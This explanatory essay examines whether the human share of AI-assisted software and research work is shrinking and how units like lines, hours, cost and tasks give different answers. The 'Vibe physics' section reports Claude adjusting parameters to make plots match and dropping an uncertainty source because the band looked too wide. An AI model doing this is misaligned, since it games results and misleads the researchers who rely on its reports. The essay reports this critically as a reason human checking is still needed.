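# The Human Share of Effort in AI-Assisted Research and Software Work: Is It Shrinking, and How Could It Be Measured?

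## What an 80–20 split could mean

The human share of AI-assisted work is the part credited to people rather than to the AI systems they used. Programmers and researchers often state it as a percentage, very often as an 80–20 split. The figure matters for estimating how many people a project needs and how far AI development could run without them. But the people who quote it disagree about whether the 80 percent belongs to humans or to AI, and they rarely say what they are counting.

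Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, is a much-quoted example. In October 2025 he dismissed AI agents, systems that carry out whole tasks with little supervision, saying that "they just don't work". Three months later he reported that he had done about 80% of his coding by hand in November 2025 and left 20% to agents, and that the shares were reversed in December, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. He called this the biggest change to how he programs in roughly two decades. In March 2026 he told a podcast that he had probably not typed a line of code since December (Ma, 2026, *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn’t written a line of code in months*).

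*The 80% Problem in Agentic Coding* quotes Karpathy's November figure in full as "80% manual+autocomplete coding". Autocomplete is itself AI (it finishes lines as the programmer types), so the human 80% already included some machine work. It is also unclear whether his percentages refer to hours, lines of code or something looser, like how a typical day felt. Ma's report treats them as shares of the code written, which is a narrower claim. Karpathy was working independently when he made the statement. He did not join Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, until May 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026). addyo, a software engineer who has seen the same shift in side projects, thinks the 80% figure for agents fits new or personal projects much better than large existing codebases, where an agent does not know the unwritten rules.

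Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave the same numbers for the same month in Kantrowitz's interview *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, saying that new models went from being able to do "like 20% of your tasks to like 80%". He was describing what AI could do, which may differ from what people handed over to it. When Brockman later put AI's share of OpenAI's code at 80%, The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company's code* (2026) noted that he might mean lines written or work in which AI had some part.

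Researchers' figures are just as mixed. The mathematician Geordie Williamson said in a talk covered by *Plus* magazine that around 80% of his research work is "somehow related to AI". That figure doesn't show how the work was divided between him and AI, since it would include a proof he wrote himself after asking a model one question. In *An AI Odyssey, Part 4*, a programmer makes a rough estimate that agents helped with 20% of his coding effort one August and about 60% some months later. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report on the future of AI, credits people with upward of 90% of its text. Its authors also used language models to discuss the structure, simulate critical reviews and help with the literature, but a percentage of text doesn't measure that help.

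### What an agent does, and what remains for the person

An agent is a language model that can use tools to edit files, run programs and look things up, and that keeps working through a task of many steps. In a typical session, a programmer types a request in plain English. The agent reads the relevant files, writes a change, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again, then returns a result minutes or hours later. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* describes his example of a dashboard for analysing video. He typed one request, and the agent worked for 30 minutes, solving problems on its own. He says the job would have taken him a weekend three months earlier.

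The person still chooses the goal, specifies it, checks the result and corrects it. *Claude Code #4* quotes at length Karpathy's advice to give the agent criteria for success instead of instructions, have it write the tests first, and then watch closely any code that matters. The mistakes that worried him had changed from typing slips to wrong assumptions about what he wanted, which agents built on without asking.

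A physics project shows most clearly how much work this can leave. *Vibe physics*, by the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz, describes how he wrote a paper in quantum field theory with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 during the last two weeks of December 2025. He allowed himself only text prompts and never edited a file. He picked a problem he was confident he could solve himself. Every leading model failed when he asked for the whole paper at once, so he had three models draft a plan of 102 tasks, which means that even the specifying was partly done by models. After three days Claude had produced a 20-page draft that soon looked professional.

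When Schwartz read it, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots match. In a later version, Claude dropped one source of uncertainty because the band looked too wide. Worse, the formula behind all the later calculations was wrong, because Claude had carried it over from a different physical system. Schwartz spent hours establishing this, then told Claude what to do about it in two sentences. He counted 50 to 60 hours of human oversight for the project, over 270 sessions and 110 drafts.

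### The units

Suppose a software project would take 100 hours of human work without AI. With AI, it takes 20 human hours at $100 an hour, 30 hours of agent running time and $500 of AI use, and AI writes 90% of the lines. The human share of the project depends on whether it is measured in hours, dollars or lines of code.

| Unit | What one counts | Calculation | AI | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
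| Output share | Lines, words or other product that each side wrote | 90 of every 100 lines | 90% | 10% |
| Working time | Hours of human work and hours of agent running time | 30 of 50 hours | 60% | 40% |
| Labour replaced | Hours the job would have taken without AI that people no longer spend | 80 of 100 hours | 80% | 20% |
| Cost share | Money spent on AI use and on people's pay | $500 of $2,500 | 20% | 80% |
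| Tasks led | Tasks in which AI, or a person, takes the lead | Needs a list of tasks | – | – |
| Contribution | How much the result owes to each side | Needs a judge | – | – |

Two members of the team could both be right if one said that AI does 80% of the work, measured by hours saved, and the other said that people still account for 80% of it, measured by money spent.

The share measured in each unit can also change for reasons that have little to do with who did what. AI's share of output rises when an agent pads its code, and Karpathy complains of agents that write 1,000 lines where 100 would do. If the invented project has 10,000 lines, AI wrote 9,000 of them, and cutting those to 900 with no loss of function would lower its share from 90% to 47%. It can also be hard to decide whose output something is. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026) puts AI's part of the revision content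 at 25.4% in a climate assessment that scientists revised with an AI assistant. If a scientist asked whether there were more points to add and then accepted some of the suggestions, AI got part of the credit. Another AI model, Google's Gemini, made the estimate, so the figure depends on that model's judgment of fair credit as well as on the rule.

AI's share of working time falls when the agent gets faster. An agent twice as fast would finish its part of the invented project in 15 hours, and AI's share of the time would drop from 60% to 43%. Anyone who tracked this number alone would conclude that people were becoming more important, even though only the agent's speed had changed.

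Labour replaced comes closest to what most people seem to mean by AI doing the work. But it depends on how many hours the job would have taken without AI, which nobody observed. If the invented project would have taken 60 hours, the figure is 67% instead of 80%. *AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed* (2026), in which researchers used AI to reproduce computational experiments, reports that AI cut effort by a factor of four to six, equivalent to replacing about 75% to 83% of the labour. The researchers compared their hours with what they remembered of similar past work. They warn that this baseline may be too high and that the figure is only a rough order of magnitude.

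Schwartz's project has the same weakness. He estimates that he would have needed three to five months alone, which is 480 to 800 hours at 160 working hours a month. He spent 50 to 60 hours, so AI replaced roughly 88% to 94% of the labour by this estimate. But a professor does not spend every working hour for months on one paper, so the true figure is probably lower. He also estimates that the project would have taken him one to two years with a graduate student, and it is not obvious which baseline to use.

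AI's share of spending depends on prices. If the same AI use cost $125 instead of $500, that share would fall from 20% to about 6%, even though the work was the same. The FABRIC researchers paid about $34 for all their AI use, which would buy about twenty minutes of a person's time at the invented project's rate. AI's share of the cost can therefore be tiny even in work where it has replaced most of the labour.

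Brockman's measure is the share of tasks that AI led, or something close to it. It requires an agreed list of tasks, and the result depends on how finely the work is divided. AI led nearly all of the 102 tasks in Schwartz's plan. Adding "choose the problem" and "find out why the central formula is wrong" would barely change that percentage, though the paper would have failed if either had been left undone. The tasks can be weighted, by hours for instance, but the result then depends largely on the weights.

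Finally, the split could describe contribution to the result, which is what people tend to care about when they argue over credit. This is hard to quantify. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on human effort in AI-assisted work, describes how it was made but gives no numerical split. AI formalized the mathematical model, wrote the simulation code, searched the literature, drafted the manuscript and produced the figures, while the human author supplied the original observation and the hypothesis, directed the work and evaluated the claims. Measured by output, AI did nearly all of the work, but a reader who sees the hypothesis as the paper's essential contribution would give the human nearly all the credit. Tian and Narayanan (2026) note in *From Formulation to Articulation* that, in mathematical research, time spent, amount of text, number of proof steps, originality and importance can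 give very different estimates, some of them highly subjective.

### Three questions behind the percentage

Even with the unit fixed, a falling human share could mean that each task needs less human work, that people work fewer hours in total, or that people have less influence on the result. Any one of these can be true without the others.

In the invented project, human hours fall from 100 to 20. If the team uses the saved time to take on five such projects, it still works 100 hours in total. If it takes on eight, it works 160 hours, even though AI has replaced 80% of the labour on each project. Something similar seems to have happened to Karpathy, who says the main effect for him was doing more rather than working faster, including projects that would not have been worth the effort before.

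There is a hint of the same in economics. *AI and the research assistant* (2026) compares papers by the same economist and finds that those disclosing AI use name more research assistants and are longer. Papers without a disclosure average 0.83 named assistants and about 52 pages. Papers whose prose only resembles AI writing show no such difference in staffing, which would make sense if polishing sentences saves some effort without changing the size of the project. These are associations, and economists may just be more likely to use AI, and disclose it, on projects that were already going to be big.

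It is harder to tell from a count of hours whether people matter less. A few of Schwartz's 50 to 60 hours determined whether the paper was correct, and each remaining hour can matter more even as the human share shrinks. A passage posted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025) gives the hopeful view: "The puzzle is still there. What's gone is the labor." But that is one person's experience of one kind of work. Claude could not find the error in Schwartz's formula in December 2025, and if a later model could, the same hours of checking would add much less. Brockman is right that people remain accountable for what their agents do, but this does not settle whether people matter less, because someone can be accountable for a result that would have been the same without them.

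One view, suggested by the reversals of Karpathy and Brockman, is that the human share is shrinking fast and will keep shrinking as agents take on longer tasks. *The Novelty Bottleneck* argues instead that human effort grows as fast as the amount of work, because every task contains some decisions that AI cannot predict and a person has to make. Tian and Narayanan doubt that the human share has a single correct percentage, because the contributions to joint work depend on one another and each way of measuring them gives a different split.

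## The case that the human share is shrinking fast

People who think the human share is falling fast point to a series of handovers, each of which leaves the person with a smaller part of the job. AI first wrote short snippets that a programmer pasted into a file. Then it wrote whole files, ran them and fixed its own bugs, and now it is starting to suggest what to try next.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* makes the case most fully. The essay describes how the company's staff use its Claude models, with data up to May 2026, and compares Claude's progress to a career. A new employee fixes a bug that someone else has described. With experience, the employee is given a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under load, and works out the method alone. The most senior people decide which problems are worth working on. Anthropic says Claude can now do the first two kinds of work,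 and that the third, setting direction, is a single-digit percentage of the total.

Anthropic responds to the objection that this last few percent is the part that matters by arguing that AI research rarely advances through sudden insight. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and an AI that could do only this would still do most of the work. Anthropic also thinks AI may eventually learn to judge what to research, as it learned to explain why a joke is funny.

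The argument therefore depends on the claims that AI already does most of the routine work and that it is getting better at the rest. There is far more evidence for the first claim than for the second.

### The company figures

Google has the longest public series of figures on AI-written code. *Over 25% of Google's code is now written by AI* (McKenna, 2024) reported that AI wrote more than a quarter of the company's new code in October 2024. *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* (Jacobs) reported that the share reached 50% in late 2025 and 75% in April 2026. The human share therefore fell from about 75% to 50% in a year, then halved in roughly six months. The halving may have been even faster, since Android Authority (2026) cites figures from February 2026 in which AI's share was still about half, though these could be the late 2025 figure repeated.

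In *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (2026), Kanchwala quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, describing the 75% as code that is AI-generated and approved by engineers. That description covers both a line that autocomplete finished and an entire file that an agent wrote. Google has been moving from autocomplete to agents, so the human effort behind each "AI-generated" line has probably fallen too, and the series may understate the decline in human effort. The series also leaves out the time engineers spend approving the code.

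Other large companies have given one-off figures. Jacobs reports that AI generated at least 65% of new code at Snap in April 2026, and 20% to 30% in some Microsoft projects a year earlier. Meta set a target for the first half of 2026 that 65% of the engineers in some teams would use AI for more than 75% of the code they commit. Google has tied AI use to some employees' performance reviews. Some of the rise may therefore come from people using AI because their employer wants them to, whether or not it saves them any work.

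The steepest change is at Anthropic. Before the company released a preview of Claude Code in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that staff merged into the shared codebase. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80%.

Some engineers say they have stopped writing code. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, quotes Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, as saying he had not made even small edits by hand for more than two months. Cherny had submitted 22 pull requests (proposed sets of changes to a codebase) in one day and 27 the day before, all written by Claude. An OpenAI researcher who posts as "roon" also said AI wrote 100% of his code. These accounts date from January 2026 and fit Karpathy's reversal a month earlier. But Cherny also said that "pretty much 100%" of code across Anthropic was AI-generated, while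 a company spokesperson told Nolan the figure was between 70% and 90%, so engineers who have stopped writing code by hand may overestimate how many of their colleagues have too.

Figures from outside these companies are much lower, though also older. Nolan cites a study in *Science* which found that AI wrote about 29% of US programmers' Python functions on the code-sharing site GitHub. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports a survey by the software company Sonar, in which 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025. That average is below half even though "significantly assisted" is a broad category.

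### Code, bugs and experiments

The typical Anthropic engineer also merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The introduction to Anthropic's essay instead compares the eightfold rise with 2021 to 2025. The two baselines can't both be exactly right, because output per engineer was flat until the end of 2024 and then started to climb. If it doubled in 2025, for example, the five-year average would be 1.2 times the 2024 level, and the rise would be less than sevenfold. The 2024 baseline is probably the better one to use because it is more specific. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since lines measure quantity and not quality. Staff polled in March 2026 estimated their own gain at about fourfold.

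The evidence on debugging is more direct. Anthropic sorts its Claude Code sessions by difficulty and has a Claude model judge whether the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. On the most open-ended problems, the success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. In one of these sessions, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging flag responsible, and confirmed a fix. It took about two hours to do what would normally have taken a person two or three days.

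A Claude model grades Claude's work, which is not ideal, and the mix of problems that staff bring to Claude changes from month to month. But Anthropic also reports that its staff have corrected Claude or taken over from it less and less often over the past year. That rate is close to a direct measure of how much work people still have to put into a session.

Another example shows why such results are hard to convert into a human share. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. That is a large amount of work if it is counted as labour replaced, but Anthropic lists it among the jobs that nobody would otherwise have done, so it didn't shorten anyone's working week.

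Claude has overtaken people on experiments with a fixed goal. Anthropic gives each new model the same kind of task, making the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing its correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The speedup depends on how slow the starting code was, so the comparison between models is more informative than the 52-fold figure itself.

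In a further test, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, so they contributed a very small share of the hours. However, the result did not carry over cleanly to the large models that Anthropic deploys.

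### Choosing the next step

Anthropic's main evidence for the second claim, that AI is getting better at the judgment people still supply, is a test of research decisions. The test used real sessions from January to March 2026 in which Anthropic researchers worked with Claude on an open-ended problem, such as a training run that kept crashing. Anthropic identified 129 moments when the researcher chose a direction that sent the session off course before it recovered. Various Claude models, given only the work up to that point, proposed a next step. A separate Claude model, with access to how the session turned out, then judged whether the proposal or the researcher's choice was better.

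Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time. Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

All 129 moments are in the test because the human choice turned out badly, so the results can't show that AI has overtaken researchers in judgment. A chess player who was shown only another player's blunders could find a better move in most of those positions and still be the weaker player. Anthropic itself says the test is not a like-for-like comparison of human and model judgment.

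Anthropic also checked 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Anthropic does not say how this varied between models. If the 20% figure holds for Mythos Preview, and one in five of a researcher's decisions were detours and the rest were strong, the model would have the better suggestion about 29% of the time. For it to have the better suggestion half the time, more than two thirds of the researcher's decisions would need to be detours. Real sessions also contain many moves that are neither detours nor strong, and nobody has tested those.

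The comparison between models is sounder, because they were all tested at the same moments and against the same human choices. The rise from 51% to 64% is only about 17 more wins in 129 comparisons, but that would be a fairly large jump to get by luck. A more serious worry is that the judge could favor the style of newer Claude models over that of older ones, although the 20% result shows that it does not simply favor whatever an AI proposes. Human judges who did not know which model made each suggestion would help settle this.

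The test gives some reason to think Claude is improving at spotting a better route when a researcher is about to go wrong. It doesn't measure how many research decisions people have handed over. A researcher who took Claude's advice at these moments would waste less time, which might make them more valuable.

### Amodei's forecast of 90%

The share of code that AI writes is the measure people cite most often to argue that the human share is shrinking. A forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, shows how much that measure depends on its definition. In March 2025 he predicted a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" within three to six months. He said AI might be writing essentially all of it in twelve months, though programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the overall design decisions.

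Seven months later, Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that this was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies it works with. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all code at Anthropic, Amodei said it did on many teams, but not uniformly. News articles reported his first answer.

*Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, published in October 2025 by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, charitably treats Amodei's forecast as being about Anthropic alone, since it had clearly failed for professional programming as a whole. It defines code as code from the sort of work that Anthropic's employees do or might have done, probably measured by what they commit to the relevant codebases. This excludes code that models produce during training, and probably also scripts that someone runs once and throws away.

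On that definition, Redwood thought that AI wrote about half of Anthropic's code. A minority of teams had reached 90%. Counting all code that was of any use, including throwaway scripts, would bring the company's figure closer to 90% than to 50%. Redwood's numbers rest partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, so they are informed estimates, not measurements. But Anthropic's later essay makes the same distinction about which code to count, saying that its leaders' estimates of 90% or more include scripts and experimental code, while the figure of over 80% counts only merged lines.

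| Date | What counts as code at Anthropic | AI's share | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before February 2025 | Merged lines | Low single digits | Anthropic |
| September 2025 | "Code written at Anthropic" | "70, 80, 90%" | Amodei, quoted by Redwood Research |
| October 2025 | Merged lines | About 50% | Redwood Research |
| October 2025 | All code of any use | Nearer 90% than 50% | Redwood Research |
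| January 2026 | Not specified | 70–90% | Spokesperson, quoted by Nolan |
| May 2026 | Merged lines | Over 80% | Anthropic |
| By May 2026 | Code including scripts and experiments | 90% or more | Anthropic's leaders, cited by Anthropic |

AI's share of merged lines rose by about 30 percentage points between October 2025 and May 2026, while the broader measure hardly changed because it was already near its maximum. Anyone who compared the broader measure from October with the share of merged lines from May might conclude that AI's share had fallen.

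By the stricter definition, Amodei's forecast missed its deadline. Redwood expected it to come true in 9 to 15 months, between December 2025 and June 2026. Whether it had by May 2026 is a close call. Anthropic's figure was "more than 80%", but its system for attributing lines has gaps, and the lines it does not credit to Claude include some that other software generated automatically. Suppose that of every 100 merged lines, Claude wrote 82, other software generated 9 and people typed 9. Claude would have written 82% of all the lines, but 90% of those written by either Claude or a person. Redwood mainly argued that Amodei had called the forecast true when it wasn't, and that Anthropic should publish the number with a proper definition. The May 2026 figure partly meets that request.

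### How cheap code inflates the share

Redwood also doubted that 90% would mean much. It guessed that engineers at a company with that share would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of code worth very little. Employees might also be using AI as much as possible to learn how it works or to test their own company's product.

For example, an engineer might have written 1,000 lines a week by hand before AI. Now she writes 500 of those lines and an agent writes the other 500. The agent also writes 4,000 lines that she would never have bothered with before, such as web pages for browsing experiment results. AI now writes 4,500 of her 5,000 lines, or 90%, but its share of the work she was already doing is 50%.

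One reader of Redwood's post objected that this could hardly apply to merged code, because good companies hold engineers responsible for the quality of what they merge, and that standard would have to have dropped a long way. The reader would have been surprised by a gain of less than fourfold at 90%. The objection is fair for bad code, but good code can also have little value. The pages for browsing results might work perfectly and pass every review, yet save the engineer only a few minutes a week.

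Anthropic's own figures allow for a good deal of code not written by Claude. If an engineer merges eight times as many lines as in 2024 and Claude writes 80% of them, the other 20% comes to 1.6 times everything the engineer merged in 2024. That increase probably didn't happen, because Claude's share is more than 80% and other software wrote some of the remaining lines. If Claude's share is 90%, the remainder is 0.8 times the 2024 amount, a drop of a fifth. So a fall in the human share from nearly 100% to below 20% doesn't establish that people write much less code than they used to.

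### Direction without a level

Someone who believes the human share is falling can accept all this and still point to the trend. If a company counts merged lines the same way every year and AI's share goes from almost nothing to over 80%, something large has changed, even if 80% is not AI's true share of the work. Redwood partly agrees. It thinks AI's share of merged lines has some predictive value and may be worth tracking because it is easier to measure than the total speedup.

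The reply works as long as the error stays about the same size, but here it probably grows. Better agents make extra code easier to produce, so the 2026 figures likely include more of it than the 2024 figures. In principle, the extra code could account for nearly the whole trend. If an engineer kept writing everything she wrote before and had an agent add four times as much, the AI share would be 80%, even though she had handed over none of her old work.

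The other evidence makes this unlikely. Cherny and roon say they have stopped writing code by hand. Anthropic describes its engineers as directing and reviewing Claude instead of typing, and they step in less often than they did a year ago. Pichai mentions a complex code migration that agents and engineers finished six times faster than engineers alone could have done a year earlier. Google needed that migration done anyway. Together, these accounts make it fairly safe to say that people at the leading AI companies now write a much smaller part of the code they would once have written themselves. It is much less safe to put a number on the decline or to assume that their working hours fell with it.

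### Figures from autumn 2026

Google's series on AI-written code may have ended. On 21 October 2026 EconoTimes was still using the 75% from April, but a day later Fraga (2026), in *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz*, reported that Pichai no longer considers the percentage relevant. Google now tracks productivity and quality. This is sensible for a company whose engineers already leave most of the writing to AI, but outsiders lose the only long series they could follow. According to the contents list of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from the same month, AI research and development as a whole is not accelerating significantly, and some components are being automated while humans remain involved.

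In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Popular AI reported in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) that OpenAI's research organization was running 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday. By that measure, AI does about 76% of the working time and people 24%. Popular AI points out that agent workdays measure running time, not output.

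A second report in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), examined where the agents' performance is still uneven. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents now independently complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. This figure is harder to inflate than running time because an agent has to finish a task for it to count. It still depends on which tasks are included, and it would rise if staff learned to hand over only the tasks agents are good at.

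Success rates varied widely around the average. According to Udinmwen, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model. In January 2026, Amodei had predicted that AI might handle most or all of software engineering from start to finish within six to twelve months. About two months before the end of that period, one of the leading AI companies still needed people for most of its hardest code.

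## The case that human effort keeps pace with the work

People who give agents bigger jobs often find that they also have more to explain and check. *The Novelty Bottleneck*, by Jacky Liang, presents a mathematical model of this experience. In the model, a task consists of E small decisions, such as what a program should do when a file is missing, so E measures the task's size. The person's effort consists of telling the agent what they want (specification), checking what it produces (verification), fixing its mistakes (correction) and dividing the task into pieces the agent can manage (decomposition).

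A person has to specify more in a larger task because the agent can reliably predict what they want for only some of the decisions. The remaining share is called the novelty fraction. If it is 0.3, the person has to make 300 decisions in a task that involves 1,000, and 3,000 in a task that involves 10,000.

Verification takes more effort as tasks grow because larger tasks produce more output, and Liang assumes that any meaningful check requires inspecting at least a fixed fraction of it. People could skip the checks if they trusted the agent completely, but Liang thinks the amount of experience they would need to know how far to trust it also grows with the task.

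According to the argument about correction, human effort grows in proportion to the length of the task. An agent's small errors add up like the steps of a random walk, so its typical distance from the intended path grows with the square root of the number of steps. If the person can tolerate a drift five times the size of a typical error, they have to step in about every 25 steps, or 40 times in a task of 1,000. If the errors were half as large, they would have to step in only every 100 steps, or 10 times, but doubling the length of the task would still double their effort. Liang makes the same point with reliability. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will get through 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time.

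Liang gives no separate argument for decomposition, and the paper's simulations leave it out.

Adding the four parts gives a total proportional to E, which Liang admits is "essentially bookkeeping". The bolder claim is that human effort either grows in proportion to E or does not grow at all. If the agent can handle the whole task, a task 100 times larger takes no extra human effort, and if it can't, the larger task takes 100 times the effort. Better agents reduce the effort per decision but never produce a middle case in which the larger task takes, say, ten times the effort.

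This claim depends on the fractions staying the same as tasks get larger. Suppose a person has to settle 10% of the decisions in a task of 100 and 1% in a task of 10,000. The person then makes 10 decisions in the small task and 100 in the large one, which is the middle case, where human effort grows but more slowly than the task. This is plausible because a large codebase repeats many choices that its owner made at the start. One of Liang's formulas also contains a middle case, since the effort it assigns to routine decisions grows with the logarithm of the task's size. If the task has no novelty and checking takes no effort, that formula gives about 20 units of effort for 1,000 decisions and 27 for 10,000. Liang calls the absence of a middle case the model's sharpest prediction and the one "most likely to be wrong".

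### Effort per decision

The simulations put numbers on the model. One unit of effort is the cost of specifying one novel decision, and fixing an error costs two units. In the medium case, the novelty fraction is 0.3, checking costs 0.05 units per decision, and the agent gets 95% of routine decisions and 30% of novel ones right. The average effort per decision is then

0.3 + 0.05 + 2 × (0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.84.

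The more capable agent gets 99% of routine decisions and 70% of novel ones right, and catches 80% of its own errors, so the person fixes only the remaining fifth. Checking costs 0.02. The novelty fraction is still 0.3, and the effort is

0.3 + 0.02 + 2 × 0.2 × (0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.3) ≈ 0.36.

The same calculation works for the other two cases, and all four results agree with the simulations to within 0.01.

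| Case | Novelty fraction | Specification | Verification | Correction | Effort per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low novelty | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| Medium novelty | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| High novelty | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 1.14 | 1.99 |
| More capable agent | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.36 |

A task of 1,000 decisions takes 840 units of human effort with the weaker agent and about 360 with the better one. A task of 10,000 decisions takes about 3,600 with the better agent. Effort therefore grows with the size of the task, but the effort for any given task falls by more than half when the agent improves. People who say the human part is shrinking are usually comparing last year's agent with this year's on the same task, while people who say effort keeps pace with the work are comparing a small task with a large one using the same agent, so both can be right.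 Total human hours would stay the same if people with the better agent took on about 2.3 times as many decisions.

Nearly all of the improvement comes from correction. Specification stays at 0.30 because the simulation does not let the better agent guess any more of what the person wants. If the novelty fraction also fell to 0.1, effort per decision would drop to about 0.14. Liang expects the fraction to shrink as agents learn from more work and once-novel tasks become routine, and says the important question is how fast this happens and for which tasks. The disagreement with people who expect the human share to vanish is therefore mostly about whether the novelty fraction will stop falling above zero, which the model does not determine.

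The simulations also make rather pessimistic assumptions about the agent. In the medium case, it gets 70% of novel decisions wrong even after the person has specified them, and fixing those errors accounts for half of total effort. If it followed 90% of such instructions correctly, effort per decision would fall from 0.84 to 0.48 with no other change.

Liang treats 1.0 as the effort a task takes without an agent, so these numbers can exceed 1 and are not percentage shares. The 1.99 in the high-novelty case means that using the agent nearly doubles the person's work. This is how the paper explains a 2025 trial by the evaluation group METR, in which experienced developers took 19% longer with AI. A value of 0.36 means "36% human" only if making a decision by hand takes exactly as much effort as describing it to an agent. If making it by hand takes three times as much, the human share is 12%.

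The paper's real-world findings loosely fit the model, but they would fit many other models too. None of them compares how much effort people spend on small and large tasks with the same agent, and testing the central claim would require that comparison.

### Amdahl's law

Liang's model borrows from a computing rule that Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967. Adding processors speeds up only the part of a program that they can share. If that part takes a fraction p of the running time, N processors make the whole program 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N) times faster. With p at 80%, ten processors make it 3.6 times faster and a hundred make it 4.8 times faster. No number of processors can make it five times faster, because the other 20% takes as long as before.

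In the human version, agents replace the processors, and novel decisions are the part people can't delegate. If agents could instantly do 80 hours of a 100-hour project, the person's 20 hours would remain, so the project would finish at most five times faster. People would then account for 100% of the project's time, although AI would do 80% of the original work.

The ceiling on the speed-up rises quickly as the human part shrinks, from ten times at 10% to twenty times at 5% and a hundred times at 1%. Liang uses the 10% case to explain Amodei's forecast that AI could fit a century of progress in biology into five to ten years. Anthropic estimates that setting direction is a single-digit percentage of its work, which would put the ceiling above ten times. Amdahl's law therefore gives good reason to doubt that current agents can produce unlimited speed-ups, but little reason to rule out very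 large ones if the human part keeps shrinking. It also treats the person's 20 hours as fixed, though AI could reduce those too, for instance by laying out the options for a decision more clearly.

Gustafson's law, a later rule, is based on the observation that people with more processors often run bigger programs. Suppose the person in the example still spends 20 hours, but has agents do 480 hours of routine work instead of 80. The human part falls to 4% of the work and the ceiling on the speedup rises to 25 times, though the person has not handed over any more of their own decisions. In the same way, AI's share of output rises when it writes extra code that engineers would never have written by hand.

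Liang also applies the model to teams, where people have to coordinate and combine their agents' output. For a task of 5,000 decisions, making agents ten times more productive reduces the best team size from 100 people to 18 and the finishing time from 100 units to 55. By the paper's formulas, total human effort falls from about 7,500 units to about 740. The team needs about a tenth of the labour but finishes less than twice as fast, so a project's speed can be a poor guide to how much human work went into it.

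### Research tasks that stay human

Economists have built similar models of research. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) divide research into generating a question, finding an idea that might answer it, designing candidates, and testing them. Someone developing a new drug might notice that nothing blocks a faulty protein, choose a family of molecules to search, pick specific molecules, and measure whether they bind. AI can help at every stage, but people still have to judge which questions are worth asking and whether a surprising result is a discovery or a fault in the equipment.

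Agrawal and colleagues assume in their model that people keep this role. They suppose that good judgment across all scientific tasks will remain hard for AI for about ten years, but they don't rule out that AI will eventually have it. Their formula also has no ceiling like the one in Amdahl's law. It multiplies the productivity of the four stages, so making one stage ten times more productive makes the whole process ten times more productive, however slow the others are.

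The ceiling also appears in a "weak links" model by the economist Charles Jones, which they describe in a footnote. If AI did all cognitive labour, about a third of the economy, at unlimited speed, output would rise by only 50%. Amdahl's law gives the same number, because removing a third of the time leaves two thirds, and 1 divided by two thirds is 1.5.

They also cite a finding that specialist laboratories hired more biologists after AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes, was released. The laboratories needed people to check and interpret the predictions. This is good evidence that making one stage of research easier can increase the human work at the next, at least for a while, but it doesn't show that the next stage will always need people.

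In *AI and the Research Team*, Fourie (2026) models a laboratory with one leader, whose attention is limited, and members who share the remaining tasks with AI. Some of those tasks always need a person. As AI takes over others, research gets cheaper and the laboratory does more of it, but each piece of research needs fewer members. Fourie proves that team size can rise and then fall, but only once.

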